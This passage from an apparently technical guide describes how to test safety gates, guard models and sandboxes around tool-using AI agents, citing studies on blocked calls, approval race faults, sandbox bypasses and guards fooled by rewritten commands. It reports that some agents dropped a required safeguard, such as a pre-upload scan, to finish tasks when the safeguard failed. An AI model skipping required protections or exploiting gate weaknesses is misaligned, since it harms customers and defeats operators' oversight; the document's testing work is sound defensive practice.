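| None | 0% | 0% | 16 of 45 |
| Argument types | 0% | 0% | 16 of 45 |
| Permitted and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 16 of 45 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and costs | 59.7% | 6.7% | 6 of 45 |
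| The same limits, with approvals and removal of secrets from output | 68.1% | 6.7% | 3 of 45 |

Prevention rose from 0 under the loosest policy to 0.681 under the strictest, while task success fell from 0.356 to 0.067. On their own, these figures suggest that a strict gate makes an agent nearly useless.

But 29 of the 45 runs failed with no policy. Success required finishing within budget and without a violation, so the injected faults and unsafe calls had probably made many runs fail before any gate was involved. The replay also had no agent to respond to a refusal, so when the gate blocked a file path outside the workspace, nothing wrote a corrected call. A live agent might have written one. Reddy and colleagues' airline agent completed more tasks with checks than without them.

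The experiment shows that limits on arguments and budgets accounted for all the blocked calls in this set, while type checks and lists of tools blocked none. It can't be used to predict how many tasks a live agent would complete. The differences in prevention and success between the two strictest policies could be due to chance.

In these results, the 95th-percentile delay fell from 14.65 milliseconds without a policy to 7.04 with the strictest one, partly because refused calls end early. The shop should therefore compare delays only for calls that ran. It should also report time spent waiting for a person separately, since code checks are usually fast; Khan measured about one millisecond of added delay per write.

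### Finishing the task without skipping the check

Tests on live agents show that a count of completed tasks can be misleading. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a report before uploading it. They made the first three calls to the safeguard fail and observed what the agents did next.

Without a gate, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the required protection in only 19. Qwen Plus completed 30 and kept the protection in 7. An evaluator who checked only whether the report had arrived would have rated both agents highly.

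With a gate, no agent lost the protection in any run. How many tasks they finished depended on the help they got after a refusal:

| Model | Completed with refusals alone | Completed with guidance on a permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from 2024 | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The gain varied by model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed almost no help. The shop can run a similar test by making `look_up_order` fail and checking whether the agent waits, finds another permitted way to read the order, or tries to pay without reading it.

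Each task needs several runs. When Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that gave reasons, the largest model completed 73 of 278 tasks in only one of its two runs. The simulated customer could say different things each time, so a single run per task can easily make a harmless change to the gate look good or bad.

### Checking what an altered call achieved

A $40 refund passes every budget check even if the customer asked for $70, so the tester has to look at the result to catch the mismatch. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever steps the agent takes.

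The shop can test altered calls by running the original and changed versions on separate copies of its test database. The final states should match if the host only normalised the call, but will differ if it clamped or rewrote the call. When they differ, a person who has read the customer's request should judge whether the result still meets it. The reviewer should also check that the agent's reply gives the amount actually paid.

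### Breaking the gate on purpose

Failures of the gate itself need separate tests. In each test, the tester should check the payment provider's records, because money may have moved even if the log shows "denied".

1. **Stop the gate.** Leave it off, then kill it halfway through a session. When Khan did this with SoundGate, calls stopped both times. After a restart, the gate also refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.
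2. **Make it hang.** Delay the verdict beyond the time limit, then check again a few minutes later, in case the refund went through after the host reported a timeout.
3. **Send it malformed data.** Khan sent 180,000 bad inputs, including random bytes, wrong types, unfinished lines and forged approvals. None led the gate to release an action, and it still handled valid requests afterwards.
4. **Remove or corrupt its facts.** *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots, rejects an action if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, the state is out of date or the policy checker raises an error. It can keep a few emergency actions available, such as stopping movement. The shop's equivalent would be handing the conversation to a person.
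5. **Send calls at the same moment.** In *ZeroGate* (2026), eight processes competed for a limit of three. Three got through and five did not. With $60 left in the budget, eight simultaneous $20 refunds should give the same result.
6. **Pause for approval.** Have the agent request a refund that needs a supervisor and an email to the customer in the same turn, then reject the refund.

The last test catches a fault in which one tool call goes ahead while another from the same step is still waiting for approval. Khan found it in all five of the agent frameworks that have an approval check before the action, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In the shop, the customer could receive an email saying that her refund was on its way while the supervisor was still deciding. Real models running on unmodified frameworks triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs.

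Sandboxes need testing too. GitLab warns that an agent job on its platform can run without its sandbox if, for example, the job lacks the necessary privileges, and that the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab can't guarantee this for projects that supply their own software image. A tester can remove the privileges and see whether the job stops.

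The tests might also be too weak to detect a fault. To check this, Khan put five deliberate errors into SoundGate's code, one at a time. An exhaustive test of short sequences caught four. The fifth mattered only when an approval and a cancellation arrived together, and a separate test of simultaneous requests caught it. The shop could similarly delete the budget rule from a test copy of its gate and confirm that the tests fail.

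### Equal calls and equal verdicts

A gate should give the same verdict to two calls with the same effect. This is easy to test if the gate is ordinary code with a good normaliser, but models used as gates can be sensitive to how a call is written. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took actions from two benchmarks and wrote each as JSON, as a Python call and as a shell command. They used code to convert every version back and confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged.

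The test used eleven models as guards. The shell form changed the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, by at most 3.4 percentage points. But four of the five models built specifically to guard agents blocked many more harmless actions. Their false-block rates on AgentDojo rose by 21 to 47 points, with TS-Guard's rising from 7.8% to 29%.

A short parser that converted the command back to its standard form removed the effect, though it would not work for arbitrary code. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested adding only blank space to the end of each action, and some guards still changed about 4% of their verdicts. Testers should measure this background variation first so they don't mistake it for an effect of the new spelling.

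These results are one reason to retest after changing the model. A new model might write shell commands where the old one used separate tools, and a guard could start blocking ordinary work. Updates to the tools or the host can also break rules and hooks.

After each such change, the shop should run two sets of tests. The first sends a fixed list of calls to the gate, including different spellings, and compares each verdict with the expected one. If the gate is ordinary code, the shop should find the cause of any difference. The second runs the whole agent repeatedly and compares the results statistically, because the agent's behaviour varies. *AgentAssay* (2026) develops methods for this that are intended to use fewer tokens.

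### Scoring a sandbox

A company choosing a sandbox may want to compare products before testing one. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a proposal from March 2026, scores them on seven layers. The strength of each layer runs from 0 to 4:

- **0:** The product enforces nothing.
- **1:** The program in the sandbox can ignore or get around the limit.
- **2:** Separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it.
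- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** The thing to protect is not there, as when a sandbox has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the user can adjust the control, and tags show where the product runs. These are the published strength scores for Claude Code and for E2B, a cloud service that runs code in microVMs:

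| Layer | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | Not covered |
| Files | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Control of individual actions | Not covered | 2 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 |

The separate scores are more useful than a total would be, because E2B's strong isolation does not protect a key that the agent can read. The scheme's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, and neither product meets that condition.

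The guide suggests combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. This overstates the protection if some actions pass through only one of them. The guide also scores a product as a user can configure it, even if the protection is off by default, as Claude Code's sandbox is. It gives no points for human approval, because the person provides the control.

Many scores also rest on weak evidence. The proposal's page marks it as pending community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly every entry came from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project offers a program that tests a sandbox from inside, but it can't detect monitoring that runs outside, and it may wrongly report that some virtual machines provide no isolation.

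*AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for whole agents, allows a hands-on test to lower a rating that does not hold up or raise one that was set too low after a reading of the code. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) uses words such as "strong" and "weak" instead of numbers, because a score "would imply precision the evidence rarely supports".

TechRadar identifies two further omissions: what happens after an agent escapes, and how quickly an alert reaches a person. A sandbox can score well for keeping logs even if nobody reads them for days. The shop can test this by having a tester try to reach the payment provider from inside the sandbox, then timing how long someone takes to notice and cancel the agent's credentials.
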